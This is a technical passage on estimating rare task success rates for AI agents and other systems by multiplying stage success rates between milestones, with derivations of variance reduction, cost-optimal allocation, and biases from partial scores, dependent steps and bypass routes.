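# Estimating rare task success from intermediate milestones: variance and bias

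## Why rare success is hard to measure, and what a milestone is

The success rate of a task is the probability that a single attempt, starting from the beginning, completes it. Running many attempts and counting the completions measures this well for most tasks, but badly when success is rare. The estimate is then usually zero, and when it isn't, it tends to be several times too high. An alternative is to choose intermediate states that every successful attempt must pass through, measure how often attempts get from each one to the next, and multiply those rates. The product usually varies less than the estimate from counting completions, but it can have a bias that more data will not remove.

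Engineers have used this approach for decades. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) describe such methods for estimating, for example, the chance that a building fails in an earthquake, which may be one in a thousand or less. They credit the earliest version to Kahn and Harris (1951). The rare event in these problems is a failure rather than a success, but the arithmetic is the same. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) applied the idea to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and read the results. Phuong and colleagues wanted to know how likely an agent was to complete tasks such as setting up its own infrastructure, but complete successes were too rare to count.

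### The plain count and its error

Suppose a task has two stages. An agent has to repair a broken script and then use the script's output to solve a problem. It passes each stage one time in 20, so it completes the task one time in 400, a success rate $p$ of 0.25%. An evaluator who does not know this rate runs $N = 100$ complete attempts.

An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown number. The evaluator's rule here is to divide the number of successes $S$ by the number of attempts:

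$$\hat p = \frac{S}{N}$$

This share is the end-to-end estimate. The quantities below describe how well such a rule would perform if the evaluator repeated the whole set of 100 attempts many times. $\mathrm{E}$ stands for the average across those repetitions.

| Quantity | In words | Formula for the count | Value when $N = 100$, $p = 1/400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | average squared distance of the estimate from its own average | $\mathrm{E}[(\hat p - \mathrm{E}\hat p)^2] = p(1-p)/N$ | 0.000025 |
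| Standard error | square root of the variance, in the same units as $p$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$ | 0.005 |
| Relative error | standard error divided by the true value | $\sqrt{(1-p)/(Np)}$ | 2 |
| Bias | average estimate minus the true value | $\mathrm{E}\hat p - p$ | 0 |
| Mean squared error | average squared distance of the estimate from the true value | $\mathrm{E}[(\hat p - p)^2] = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$ | 0.000025 |

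The bias is zero because each attempt scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the average score over $N$ attempts has expected value $p$. This helps very little in the example, because 100 attempts cannot produce an estimate close to 0.25%. The chance that all 100 fail, giving an estimate of 0%, is $(1 - 1/400)^{100}$, or about 78%. In another 19.5% of cases exactly one attempt succeeds and the evaluator reports 1%, four times the true rate. In the remaining 2.6% or so, the estimate is at least eight times the true rate. The estimates average out to 0.25% only over a long series of evaluations that nobody is going to run.

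A standard error of half a percentage point would be excellent for a task with a success rate of 50%. For a rate of 0.25% it is twice the size of the rate itself. This is why Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, judge error relative to the probability: an estimate of zero is then a substantial error, however small the gap looks in absolute terms. When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1 and the relative error simplifies to

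$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Here $Np$ is the expected number of successes, so a long run of attempts helps only if it is long enough to contain some successes. With 100 attempts, the expected number of successes is 0.25 and the relative error is 200%. Beck and Zuev rearrange the formula to show that a target relative error $\delta$ requires $1/(p\delta^2)$ attempts. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected successes, or 40,000 attempts in the example.

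Running this many attempts with AI agents takes a lot of compute. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 attempts by coding agents. They used 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, 40,000 attempts at one task would use about 17 billion tokens.

An evaluator who runs no attempts and always reports a success rate of zero has no variance and a bias of −1/400, which gives a mean squared error of 0.00000625. That is about a quarter of the mean squared error from counting successes in 100 attempts, and counting needs 399 attempts to match it. Nobody should report zero for every hard task. Accepting some bias can be worthwhile when the variance is this large, but a low mean squared error alone does not prove that doing so was sensible.

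### What zero successes rule out

An evaluator with no successes in 100 attempts has learned something. A high success rate would almost certainly have produced at least one, so the evaluator can exclude high rates. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain the standard calculation to surgeons, who face the same problem with complications that they have not yet seen. They take it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If attempts do not influence one another, $n$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

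$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all $n$ independent attempts at a task fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is approximately $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 straight failures, for example, the upper limit is about 3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the approximation is good once $n$ is above 30.

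In the example, that limit is twelve times the true rate. It is valid, since an upper limit only has to lie above the true rate, but it is a poor estimate. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The limits ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations. A surgeon with no such injuries in a short series could not rule out that the operation was very dangerous.

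### Milestones, stages and starting states

A milestone is an observable intermediate state that marks partial progress through a task. In the example, the repaired script is a milestone, and the finished task is the last one. A stage is the stretch between one milestone and the next. Its stage success rate is the probability that an attempt that has reached the previous milestone will reach the next. These rates are higher than the success rate for the whole task, which makes them easier to measure. If a stage has a success rate of one in 20, the chance that 100 attempts at it all fail is only 0.6%.

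On average, only five of 100 complete attempts get as far as the repaired script, so an evaluator who wants 100 attempts at the second stage has to start them from that point. One option is to start from a reached state, meaning a milestone state the agent arrived at by itself. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) did this in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They saved the text of every attempt that passed a milestone, along with the number of messages the agent had left, and began each attempt at the next stage from one of these saved attempts, chosen at random.

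The other option is a prepared state, which the evaluator builds. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions to the earlier parts of a task and let the agent continue from there. A large advantage of prepared states is that an evaluator can use them even when the agent has never got that far. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that prepared states may also differ from anything the agent would have produced. This difference can bias the result.

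Milestones also let us compute a partial score, the fraction of steps or checks that an attempt passes, whether or not it completes the task. An attempt that repairs the script and then gets stuck scores one half. In the example, the partial score averaged over many attempts is 2.6%, about ten times the success rate, so neither should be treated as a rough estimate of the other.

The gap matters most when an attempt counts only if it passes every step. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do structural engineering, scores each check on an attempt as 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so a single failure makes the result 0. It uses this rule because one missing or inconsistent file can invalidate an engineering result that otherwise looks plausible. The benchmark keeps the individual checks for diagnosis but gives no credit for them.

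### The chain rule

What connects the stage success rates to the success rate of the whole task is the chain rule of probability. For any two events, the probability that both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given that one. Write $M_1$ for reaching the repaired script and $M_2$ for finishing the task. If no attempt can finish without the repaired script, then every attempt in $M_2$ is also in $M_1$, and "both" means the same as "finished":

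$$P(M_2) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1) = \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{400}$$

The same step, repeated, covers any number of milestones $n$:

$$P(M_n) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

Højmark and colleagues explain that this requires the milestones to be necessary and attempts to pass them in a fixed order. An attempt that succeeds by another route contributes nothing to the product. In the engineering problems that Beck and Zuev treat, both conditions hold automatically because each intermediate event is the final event with a lower threshold. For example, a tower that sways by a metre has already swayed by half a metre. The conditions aren't guaranteed to hold for an AI agent's task, so somebody has to judge whether the agent could have succeeded without passing the milestones in order.

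The chain rule does not require the stages to be independent. A clean repair may make the second stage easier, and the equation still holds as long as $P(M_2 \mid M_1)$ is an average over the repaired scripts the agent produces in complete attempts. The evaluator doesn't know the true probabilities in the equation, so the milestone estimate replaces each one with a separately measured stage success rate. The estimate therefore has its own variance and may be biased.

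### Estimating, bounding and comparing

Evaluators use milestones for three different jobs, and it is easy to take evidence about one of them as evidence about another.

An estimate of the probability of complete success should be close to the true value $p$, and an error in either direction counts against it. The natural test is to compare the milestone estimate with the plain count on tasks easy enough for the count to work. Højmark and colleagues did this for ten tasks.

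When no attempt at any stage has succeeded, which this report calls an all-zero record, the evaluator can only bound the success rate. The milestone estimate is then zero multiplied by zero, which is useless, but the evaluator can still calculate an upper limit. Setting that limit below the true rate is a serious error, while setting it far too high is merely unhelpful. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study such records, which they call clean sheets, and ask how small a risk they can certify for an agent that may try many times after its release. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* contains a warning against using these limits as cautious estimates in further calculations, because when an analyst combines several rule-of-three limits, the pessimism compounds beyond the 5% level that each of them had.

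Upper limits don't show how much two agents, or two medical treatments, differ. If one agent has failed all of its 100 attempts and another all of its 1,000, their limits are 3% and 0.3%, but the gap reflects only the number of attempts. Counting rare successes is not much more informative. If the agent from the example and one twice as likely to succeed each make 100 attempts, there is a 47% chance that neither succeeds at all. Noise is a problem even when success is common. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points between two single runs may therefore be chance.

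Milestones supply many more events to compare, but the comparison only shows which agent reaches the milestone more often. An agent that repairs the script one time in 10 and, after a repair, solves the problem one time in 40 reaches the milestone twice as often as the original agent but solves the problem equally often overall. Final results can also mislead about a particular skill. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on long computer-security tasks, includes a test of whether an agent can reuse a state it set up earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, at first seemed poor at this, but the checkpoints showed that in most of its failures it had never reached the state it was supposed to reuse.

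## Proofs: when milestones reduce variance

### Recording milestones during complete attempts

Milestones do not improve the estimate of $p$ if the evaluator only records them during complete attempts. Suppose $N$ attempts start from the beginning, $N_1$ of them repair the script, and $N_2$ of those go on to solve the problem. Multiplying the two stage fractions gives

$$\frac{N_1}{N}\times\frac{N_2}{N_1}=\frac{N_2}{N}$$

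which is the end-to-end estimate. The middle count cancels, and with more milestones all the middle counts cancel. If five of 100 attempts repair the script and none of the five solves the problem, the product is 0.05 × 0, the same zero as before. The records do show where the agent gets stuck. But a steadier estimate requires either more attempts at the later stages or an assumption that makes other data relevant to them.

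Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, work out how much such an assumption can reduce variance. In their example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor sees one version at random, some click through to a checkout page that all the versions share, and a few of those buy. The shop can estimate one version's sale rate by counting sales among the people who saw it, or by multiplying that version's click rate by the purchase rate among everyone who reached the checkout, whichever version they saw. The second method is a simple case of temporal difference learning, a family of methods that estimate the value of a state from the estimated values of the states that follow it.

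Suppose one visitor in 20 clicks, one in 20 of those buys, and each version has 100 visitors. Counting sales for a single version then has a relative error of 200%, the same as counting completions in the running example. Pooling raises the number of people at the checkout from about five to about 500. By Cheikhi and Russo's formula, the mean squared error falls by a factor of about 17.5, which lowers the relative error to 48%.

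The gain depends on how many of the visits to a later state come from other starting points. If they all come from the start being studied, as they do for an evaluator with one agent and one starting point, there is nothing to pool and no gain. Cheikhi and Russo tested this on a simulated 20-step process, varying the step at which paths from different starts first met. The later the paths met, the smaller the gain, and when they met only at the end, the two methods produced identical estimates.

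Someone testing several versions of an agent could pool the second-stage results from all of them. This assumes that the chance of solving the problem from a repaired script does not depend on which version repaired it. If it does, the estimate is biased. The shop has the same problem if buyers' behaviour at the checkout depends on the page they came from. It could remove the bias by keeping separate checkout records for each version, but without pooling, the estimate is the plain count again. For agents the assumption looks hard to defend, since a version that is better at repairing scripts is probably also better at using them.

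Pooling is most tempting when comparing two options. In another simulation by Cheikhi and Russo, with 120 steps and five states at each step, temporal difference learning cut the mean squared error by a factor of about five for the value of one starting state and by a factor of up to 100 for the difference between two. The estimates for both starting states use the same value for the state where their paths meet, so an error in that value cancels out in the difference. In the web shop, clicks alone therefore decide which version ranks higher. Pooling would wrongly favor the agent in the previous section that repairs the script twice as often as its rival but solves the problem no more often.

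*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) studies the rare-event version of this problem. A direct count requires following every attempt to its end. Temporal difference methods can also use short fragments of attempts, because they require the estimate at each state to be consistent with the estimates at the states that follow it.

### Making extra attempts at later stages

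Without such an assumption, the evaluator has to collect more data on the later stages by starting attempts there from saved or prepared states. Let the task have $k$ stages with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_k$, whose product is $p$. The evaluator makes $N$ attempts at each stage, all independent, and $\hat p_i$ is the share that succeed at stage $i$. The calculation assumes that the starting states are typical of those in complete attempts, so that each attempt at stage $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$.

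The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The milestone estimate therefore averages out to $p$ and has no bias. Its variance is the mean of its square minus $p^2$, and the mean of its square is again a product, with one factor per stage:

$$\mathrm{E}[\hat p_i^2] = p_i^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N} = p_i^2\left(1+\frac{a_i}{N}\right), \qquad a_i = \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

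Here $a_i$ is the ratio of failures to successes at stage $i$. It is 19 for a stage with a success rate of one in 20. Multiplying the factors and subtracting $p^2$ gives the exact variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k}\hat p_i\right) = p^2\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(1+\frac{a_i}{N}\right)-1\right]$$

L’Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, give this result for stages that are all equally hard. The variance of the plain count fits the same form, because $1/p_i = 1 + a_i$ and so $1/p$ is the product of all the $(1+a_i)$:

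$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} = p^2\cdot\frac{1}{N}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1+a_i)-1\right]$$

Dividing both by $p^2$ gives the relative variance, which is the square of the relative error. With two stages it comes to

$$\text{milestones: } \frac{a_1+a_2}{N}+\frac{a_1a_2}{N^2} \qquad\qquad \text{plain count: } \frac{a_1+a_2}{N}+\frac{a_1a_2}{N}$$

The two variances differ only in the last term. In the running example, with $N = 100$, the relative variance is 0.38 + 0.0361 = 0.4161 for the milestone estimate and 0.38 + 3.61 = 3.99 for the plain count, which is 9.6 times higher. The milestone estimate has a relative error of about 65% instead of 200%, and it is zero about 1.2% of the time instead of 78%.

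The 3.61 arises because only about five of the 100 complete attempts reach the second stage. Estimating a one-in-20 success rate from five attempts gives a relative variance of 19/5, or 3.8, and the first stage adds 0.19, for a total of 3.99. Nearly all the noise in the plain count comes from the second stage, which the evaluator rarely observes, so extra attempts help there.

The inequality holds for any number of stages. Consider the function

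$$f(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1+a_it)$$

No $a_i$ is negative, so multiplying out the brackets gives a polynomial without negative coefficients. Such a polynomial is convex for $t \ge 0$, which means that between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. Take the points at $t=0$, where $f = 1$, and at $t=1$, where $f = 1/p$. At $t = 1/N$ the line has height $1 + (1/p-1)/N$, and therefore

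$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(1+\frac{a_i}{N}\right)-1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

Multiplying both sides by $p^2$ gives the variance of the milestone estimate on the left and that of the plain count on the right. They are equal only if $N = 1$ or at most one stage can fail. Otherwise, the milestone estimate has the lower variance.

Højmark and colleagues published a proof of the same inequality, but their formula for the variance of a product is only a first-order approximation. It keeps the sum of the $a_i/N$ and omits the terms of order $1/N^2$ and higher. The omitted terms are all positive, so the proof applies to a quantity somewhat smaller than the true variance. The inequality also holds for the exact variance, as the convexity argument shows, but the size of the gain changes. For the running example, the first-order formula gives a reduction by a factor of 10.5, and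 the exact formula gives 9.6. Their ten million simulations of the example gave 9.5.

The gap widens with fewer attempts. At $N = 20$ the first-order formula still gives 10.5, but the true reduction is 7.1. L'Ecuyer and colleagues state that, for $k$ equally hard stages, the approximation is safe only if $N$ is much larger than $(k-1)a$, where $a$ is the common value of the $a_i$. That product is 19 in the example, so 100 attempts per stage barely meets the condition.

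Milestones can reduce variance enormously when the event is very rare. L’Ecuyer and colleagues consider an event with probability $10^{-20}$, split into 20 stages that each have a one in ten chance of success. With 1,000 attempts per stage, the variance of the estimate is about $1.8\times10^{-41}$. Estimating the probability directly from the fraction of 1,000 attempts that succeed gives a variance of $10^{-23}$, more than $10^{17}$ times as large. They warn that this setting is unrealistic, because it is difficult to make all the stages equally hard and the stage estimates are not usually independent.

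Stage estimates are not independent when the evaluator restarts many attempts from the same few reached states. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, show that this adds a separate term to the variance whenever states at the same milestone differ in their chance of eventual success. In their example, half of all attempts reach the milestone in a state from which one in 1,000 succeeds, and another 1% reach it in a state from which one in ten does. Two thirds of all successes come from that 1%. An evaluator who has saved only a handful of states may well have none with the higher success rate, and restarting more attempts from the saved states cannot correct for that.

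### Comparing at equal cost

Comparing $N$ complete attempts with $N$ attempts at each stage favours the milestone estimate, because it uses more stage attempts. If the evaluator stops a complete attempt as soon as it fails a stage, 100 complete attempts include 100 attempts at the first stage and about five at the second, or 105 stage attempts. The milestone estimate uses 200. With 200 stage attempts, the evaluator could make about 190 complete attempts, which would reduce the relative variance of the plain count from 3.99 to 2.09. That is about five times the milestone estimate's relative variance of 0.4161, instead of 9.6 times.

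The larger figure applies if failed attempts don't stop early. An agent that has botched the repair may keep working until it runs out of time or messages. Højmark and colleagues allowed up to 30 messages per complete attempt and required the agent to submit an answer at each milestone. A wrong submission is a clear signal to stop. Without such a signal, somebody has to decide when an attempt has failed, and how much time and how many messages this saves on complete attempts depends on how quickly they decide.

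The gain also depends on where the milestone divides the task. The table compares three ways of dividing a task with a success rate of one in 400. Each stage attempt uses the same amount of resources, failed attempts stop early, and the milestone estimate uses 200 stage attempts in total.

| Success rate of stage 1, stage 2 | Reduction in variance at 100 attempts per stage, ignoring cost | Same, at equal cost | At equal cost, with the best split of attempts |
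|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20, 1/20 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1/2, 1/200 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1/200, 1/2 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 1.6 |

In the last row, milestones make the estimate slightly worse. Nearly all the difficulty lies before the milestone, so the half of the evaluator's attempts that go to the second stage would have been more useful on the first. The variance inequality still holds, but it compares equal numbers of attempts at each stage and does not guarantee a better estimate for the same total effort.

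A second stage that uses many more resources than the first can have the same effect. If a first-stage attempt uses 1 unit and a second-stage attempt uses 20, then 100 complete attempts use 200 units and the milestone estimate uses 2,100. The milestone estimate uses 10.5 times the resources but reduces variance only by a factor of 9.6, so complete attempts give lower variance for the same resources.

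The remedy is to stop dividing the attempts equally. Lagnoux (2006), in a paper also called *Rare Event Simulation*, derives the best allocation for splitting, the simulation method that restarts copies from states already reached on the way to a rare event. If an attempt at stage $i$ costs $c_i$, the number of attempts $n_i$ should be proportional to

$$n_i \propto \sqrt{\frac{a_i}{c_i}}$$

This puts more attempts on hard stages and fewer on expensive ones. With a total budget $C$, the relative variance is then approximately

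$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt{a_ic_i}\right)^2$$

For the task in the last row of the table, the rule assigns 187 of the 200 attempts to the first stage, which turns the small loss into a 1.6-fold gain. For the task with the resource-intensive second stage, it assigns about 384 attempts to the first stage and 86 to the second, and the variance is about 1.35 times lower than that of complete attempts using the same total resources.

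With this allocation, the milestone estimate never does worse than the plain count at equal cost, at least to first order. To see why, write $q_i$ for the probability that a complete attempt reaches stage $i$ at all. One complete attempt then costs $\sum q_ic_i$ on average, and the relative variance of $N$ of them is $\sum (a_i/q_i)$ divided by $N$. Multiplying cost by relative variance gives

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_ic_i\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{a_i}{q_i}\right) \;\ge\; \left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt{a_ic_i}\right)^2$$

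The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and its right-hand side is the same quantity for the milestone estimate.

The rule requires the stage success rates, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. Lagnoux and Lezaud start with a small trial run to get rough values. This works if the trial run contains some successes at every stage, but it doesn't address how to divide up attempts when every stage has returned only failures.

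### How many milestones to use

If two stages are better than one, more might be better still. Suppose an evaluator can place milestones anywhere and makes all $k$ stages equally hard, so that each has a success rate of $p^{1/k}$. With $N$ attempts per stage, the relative variance is approximately

$$\frac{k\left(p^{-1/k}-1\right)}{N}$$

This keeps falling as $k$ grows, towards a limit of $\ln(1/p)/N$. But every new stage brings another $N$ attempts with it. If the evaluator can afford only $T$ stage attempts in total, and all of them cost the same, each stage gets $T/k$ and the relative variance becomes

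$$\frac{k^2\left(p^{-1/k}-1\right)}{T}$$

Now there is a best number. The next table gives both cases for the running example, calculated with the exact formula, so the values differ a little from the two approximations.

| Number of stages | Success rate of each stage | Relative variance with 100 attempts per stage | Relative variance with 400 stage attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain count) | 0.25% | 3.99 | 0.998 |
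| 2 | 5% | 0.416 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 47% | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| 16 | 69% | 0.075 | 0.334 |

With 100 attempts at every stage, most of the improvement comes from the first milestone, and going from eight stages to sixteen adds little. With a fixed total of 400 attempts, four stages are best, though three or five come within about 5% of the minimum. Eight stages do about as well as two, and sixteen do clearly worse because each stage gets only 25 attempts.

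Lagnoux shows that the best stage success rate under a fixed total is about 0.2, however rare the final event is, so a rarer event needs more stages of about the same difficulty. For a probability of $10^{-12}$ she recommends 16 intermediate thresholds, which makes 17 stages. L'Ecuyer and colleagues arrive at a rate of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, which would mean three stages in the running example. The two rates differ because L'Ecuyer and colleagues simplify by treating the chance of failing a stage as 1. The difference hardly matters in practice, because choosing three stages or four changes the variance by about 3%.

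An evaluator deciding whether to add another milestone to an existing set can use a simpler test. Let $\beta$ be the success rate of the stage that the new milestone would divide. With $n$ attempts, the undivided stage contributes about $(1/\beta-1)/n$ to the relative variance. Divided into two equally hard halves with $n/2$ attempts each, it contributes $4(1/\sqrt{\beta}-1)/n$. The second figure is smaller only if $1/\sqrt{\beta} > 3$, or equivalently $\beta < 1/9$. Lagnoux and Lezaud prove the same cut-off for splitting. In the running example, both stages have a success rate of one in 20, so dividing each is worthwhile. The resulting stages succeed 22% of the time, so dividing them again is not worthwhile.

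Choosing the stages well changes how the cost grows as success becomes rarer. The cost of a plain count grows in proportion to $1/p$. With the best number of equally hard stages, the number of stage attempts needed for a relative error of $\delta$ is roughly

$$\frac{1.54\,\left(\ln(1/p)\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Estimating the success rate to within a relative error of 10% takes about 5,600 stage attempts in the running example, instead of 40,000 complete attempts. For a task with a success rate of one in a million, it would take about 29,500 stage attempts instead of 100 million complete ones.

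The analysis so far assumes that a stage attempt takes the same compute however the evaluator divides the task. Usually a shorter or easier stage should take less, which favors using more milestones. Lagnoux analyzes several formulas for the compute per attempt. If it is inversely proportional to the stage success rate, the best rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.52, and the best number of thresholds for a probability of $10^{-12}$ rises from 16 to 41. In the running example this would mean about nine stages instead of four. She also considers a random walk that moves one step up or down at a time and fails when it drops below its starting point. In that case, the compute for a stage approaches zero as the stage gets easier, and the variance keeps falling however many thresholds she adds.

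Agent evaluations probably lie between these cases. A short stage takes fewer actions, but each attempt still has the fixed overhead of restoring the saved files and having the model read the transcript up to that point. This overhead tends to grow for later stages, where the transcript is longer, and it limits how finely an evaluator can usefully divide a task.

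## Proofs: how bias arises when every step must succeed

Multiplying stage estimates does not cause bias by itself. As the previous section showed, the milestone estimate averages out to $p$ if each independent stage estimate averages out to the rate that the chain rule requires. The trouble starts when an evaluator multiplies some other quantity. Write $p_i$ for the correct rate at stage $i$ and $r_i$ for the value that the evaluator's estimate of it averages out to. Then

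$$\frac{\text{average milestone estimate}}{p}=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

Errors in the same direction compound. If ten stage estimates are each 10% too low on average, their product is 65% too low. If each is 10% too high, the product is 2.6 times the true rate.

Some errors of this kind shrink towards zero as data accumulate. One example arises when an analyst, to avoid estimates of zero, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record of every stage. In the running example, with a true rate of 5% at both stages and 100 attempts at each, the adjusted stage estimates average 5.9%, and their product is on average 38% too high. With only ten attempts per stage, the product averages more than six times the true value. The other biases in this section do not shrink with more attempts.

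### Reading a partial score as a success rate

Suppose a task has $k$ equally weighted steps. Let $s$ be the mean partial score over many attempts and $c$ the probability that an attempt passes all $k$ steps. A complete attempt scores 1 and no attempt scores below 0, so $s$ cannot be lower than $c$. An incomplete attempt has failed at least one step, so it scores at most $1-1/k$. Therefore

$$s \;\le\; c+(1-c)\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) \;=\; 1-\frac{1-c}{k}$$

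and rearranging gives the possible range for the completion rate:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-k(1-s)\bigr)\;\le\; c\;\le\; s$$

Both limits are attainable. The completion rate equals $s$ if every attempt passes all of the steps or none. It equals the lower limit if the failures are spread over as many attempts as possible.

| Mean partial score | Completion rate with 5 steps | With 10 steps | With 20 steps |
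|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50–90% | 0–90% | 0–90% |
| 95% | 75–95% | 50–95% | 0–95% |
| 99% | 95–99% | 90–99% | 80–99% |

An agent that passes 90% of the steps in a ten-step task on average may complete the whole task anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. If the steps were independent and equally hard, it would complete the task 35% of the time. A partial score guarantees some completions only if it is above $1-1/k$, where $k$ is the number of steps. Reading a partial score as a success rate can therefore only overestimate success, and on long tasks the error can be as large as the score itself.

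Publishing the pass rate of each step narrows the range. Let $u_i$ be the share of all attempts that pass step $i$. An attempt that passes every step passes the hardest one, so $c$ cannot exceed the smallest $u_i$. The chance of failing at least one step is at most the sum of the chances of failing each. Together these give the Fréchet bounds, which hold whatever the dependence between the steps:

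$$\max\left(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-u_i)\right)\;\le\; c\;\le\;\min_i u_i$$

If four of five steps have a pass rate of 99% and the fifth has a pass rate of 54%, the mean score is 90%. Given only that mean, the completion rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Knowing the separate pass rates narrows the range to between 50% and 54%. The lower limit stays the same because the failure rates still add up to $k(1-s)$. The upper limit falls because it is now the pass rate of the worst step instead of the mean.

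*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) defines a partial score with unequal weights and keeps it separate from completion. One task is to repair a program that sends too many database queries. Finding the cause earns 25%, a fix that reduces the queries earns 35%, and preserving the data and passing the tests earn 20% each. A fix that fails only the tests therefore scores 80%. With unequal weights, the lower limit on completion becomes $1-(1-s)/w$, where $w$ is the smallest weight, because a failed attempt can lose as little as $w$. The paper uses the partial score as its main measure when repeated complete success is close to zero. The score can still separate a weak agent from a weaker one, but it doesn't show that either ever finishes.

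### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the pass rates of all the steps gives the probability that every step succeeds if the steps are independent. For agents they probably aren't. Khanal and colleagues expect errors to cluster because "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

Suppose half of all attempts start with a correct understanding of the instructions and pass each of five steps with probability 0.9. The other half start with a misunderstanding and pass each step with probability 0.1. Within each half the steps are independent, and every attempt tries all five. Each step then has an overall pass rate of 50%, and multiplying five such rates gives 3.1%. The true completion rate is

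$$\frac{0.9^5+0.1^5}{2}=29.5\%$$

Nearly all completions come from the stronger half, and the overall pass rates don't show that the same attempts keep succeeding. When attempts differ in quality like this, the product of the overall rates is too low, because the average of $q^k$ over attempts is never less than the $k$-th power of the average $q$.

The chain rule requires the pass rate among attempts that have passed every earlier step:

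| Step | Share of the remaining attempts that understood the instructions | Success rate at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90.0% |

These five rates multiply to 29.5%, as they should. They rise because attempts with a misunderstanding drop out, mostly at the first step, not because any single attempt improves. The steps are still dependent, but the conditional rates account for that.

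Prepared states can undo this. If an evaluator builds the state after step four and starts fresh attempts from it, half of those attempts will also misread the instructions, so the measured rate at step five will be 50% instead of 90%. Doing the same at every step brings the milestone estimate back to 3.1%. Most of the attempts that misread the instructions would have failed before reaching the prepared states, so the measured rates are not the conditional rates, even though each attempt starts after the earlier steps.

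Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a hidden factor makes every attempt in a series succeed or every attempt fail. The factor is favorable with probability $r$. If each of two milestones is tested in its own fresh series, each has a success rate of $r$, and the product is $r^2$. But within a single series, success at the first milestone guarantees success at the second, so the agent completes the task with probability $r$. When $r$ is 1/20, the milestone estimate is 1/400, which is 20 times too low. Reactor engineers call this kind of dependence a common-cause failure, as when one fault disables several safety systems at once.

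Restarting from reached states solves the problem only if the saved state includes the shared cause. If the agent wrote down its interpretation of the instructions, a restarted attempt inherits it through the transcript. But if the cause is an outside service that works only on some days, an attempt restarted a week later may run under different conditions from the attempt that reached the milestone.

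An evaluator who assumes nothing about dependence between stages can use only the upper Fréchet bound. If two stages each have a success rate of one in 20 from fresh starts, the completion rate can be at most one in 20. The other factor of 20 in the milestone estimate comes entirely from an assumption about dependence. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues connect this to Bishop and Povyakalo's result on testing the components of a system. If a system fails only when all its components fail, and the failures may depend on one another in any way, separate tests of the components give no better bound than the same number of tests of the whole system. The product bound for agents from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues requires that, after every possible history, the next attempt succeeds no more often than the measured rate. Limiting only the average success rate is not enough, as the example with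 the hidden factor shows.

Dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose an agent passes each of two steps half the time when it has its full allowance of messages. Passing the first step uses up most of the allowance, so only 20% of the attempts that pass it also pass the second. The true completion rate is 10%, but multiplying the pass rates from separate tests with a full allowance gives 25%. An evaluator can avoid this error by carrying over the number of messages left, as Højmark and colleagues did.

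### Successes that bypass the milestones

The chain rule also requires that every success pass through every milestone. If some successes don't, then the true rate is

$$p=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i+o$$

where $o$ is the probability of succeeding by any other route. Even a perfect milestone estimate measures only the product, so it is too low by $o$.

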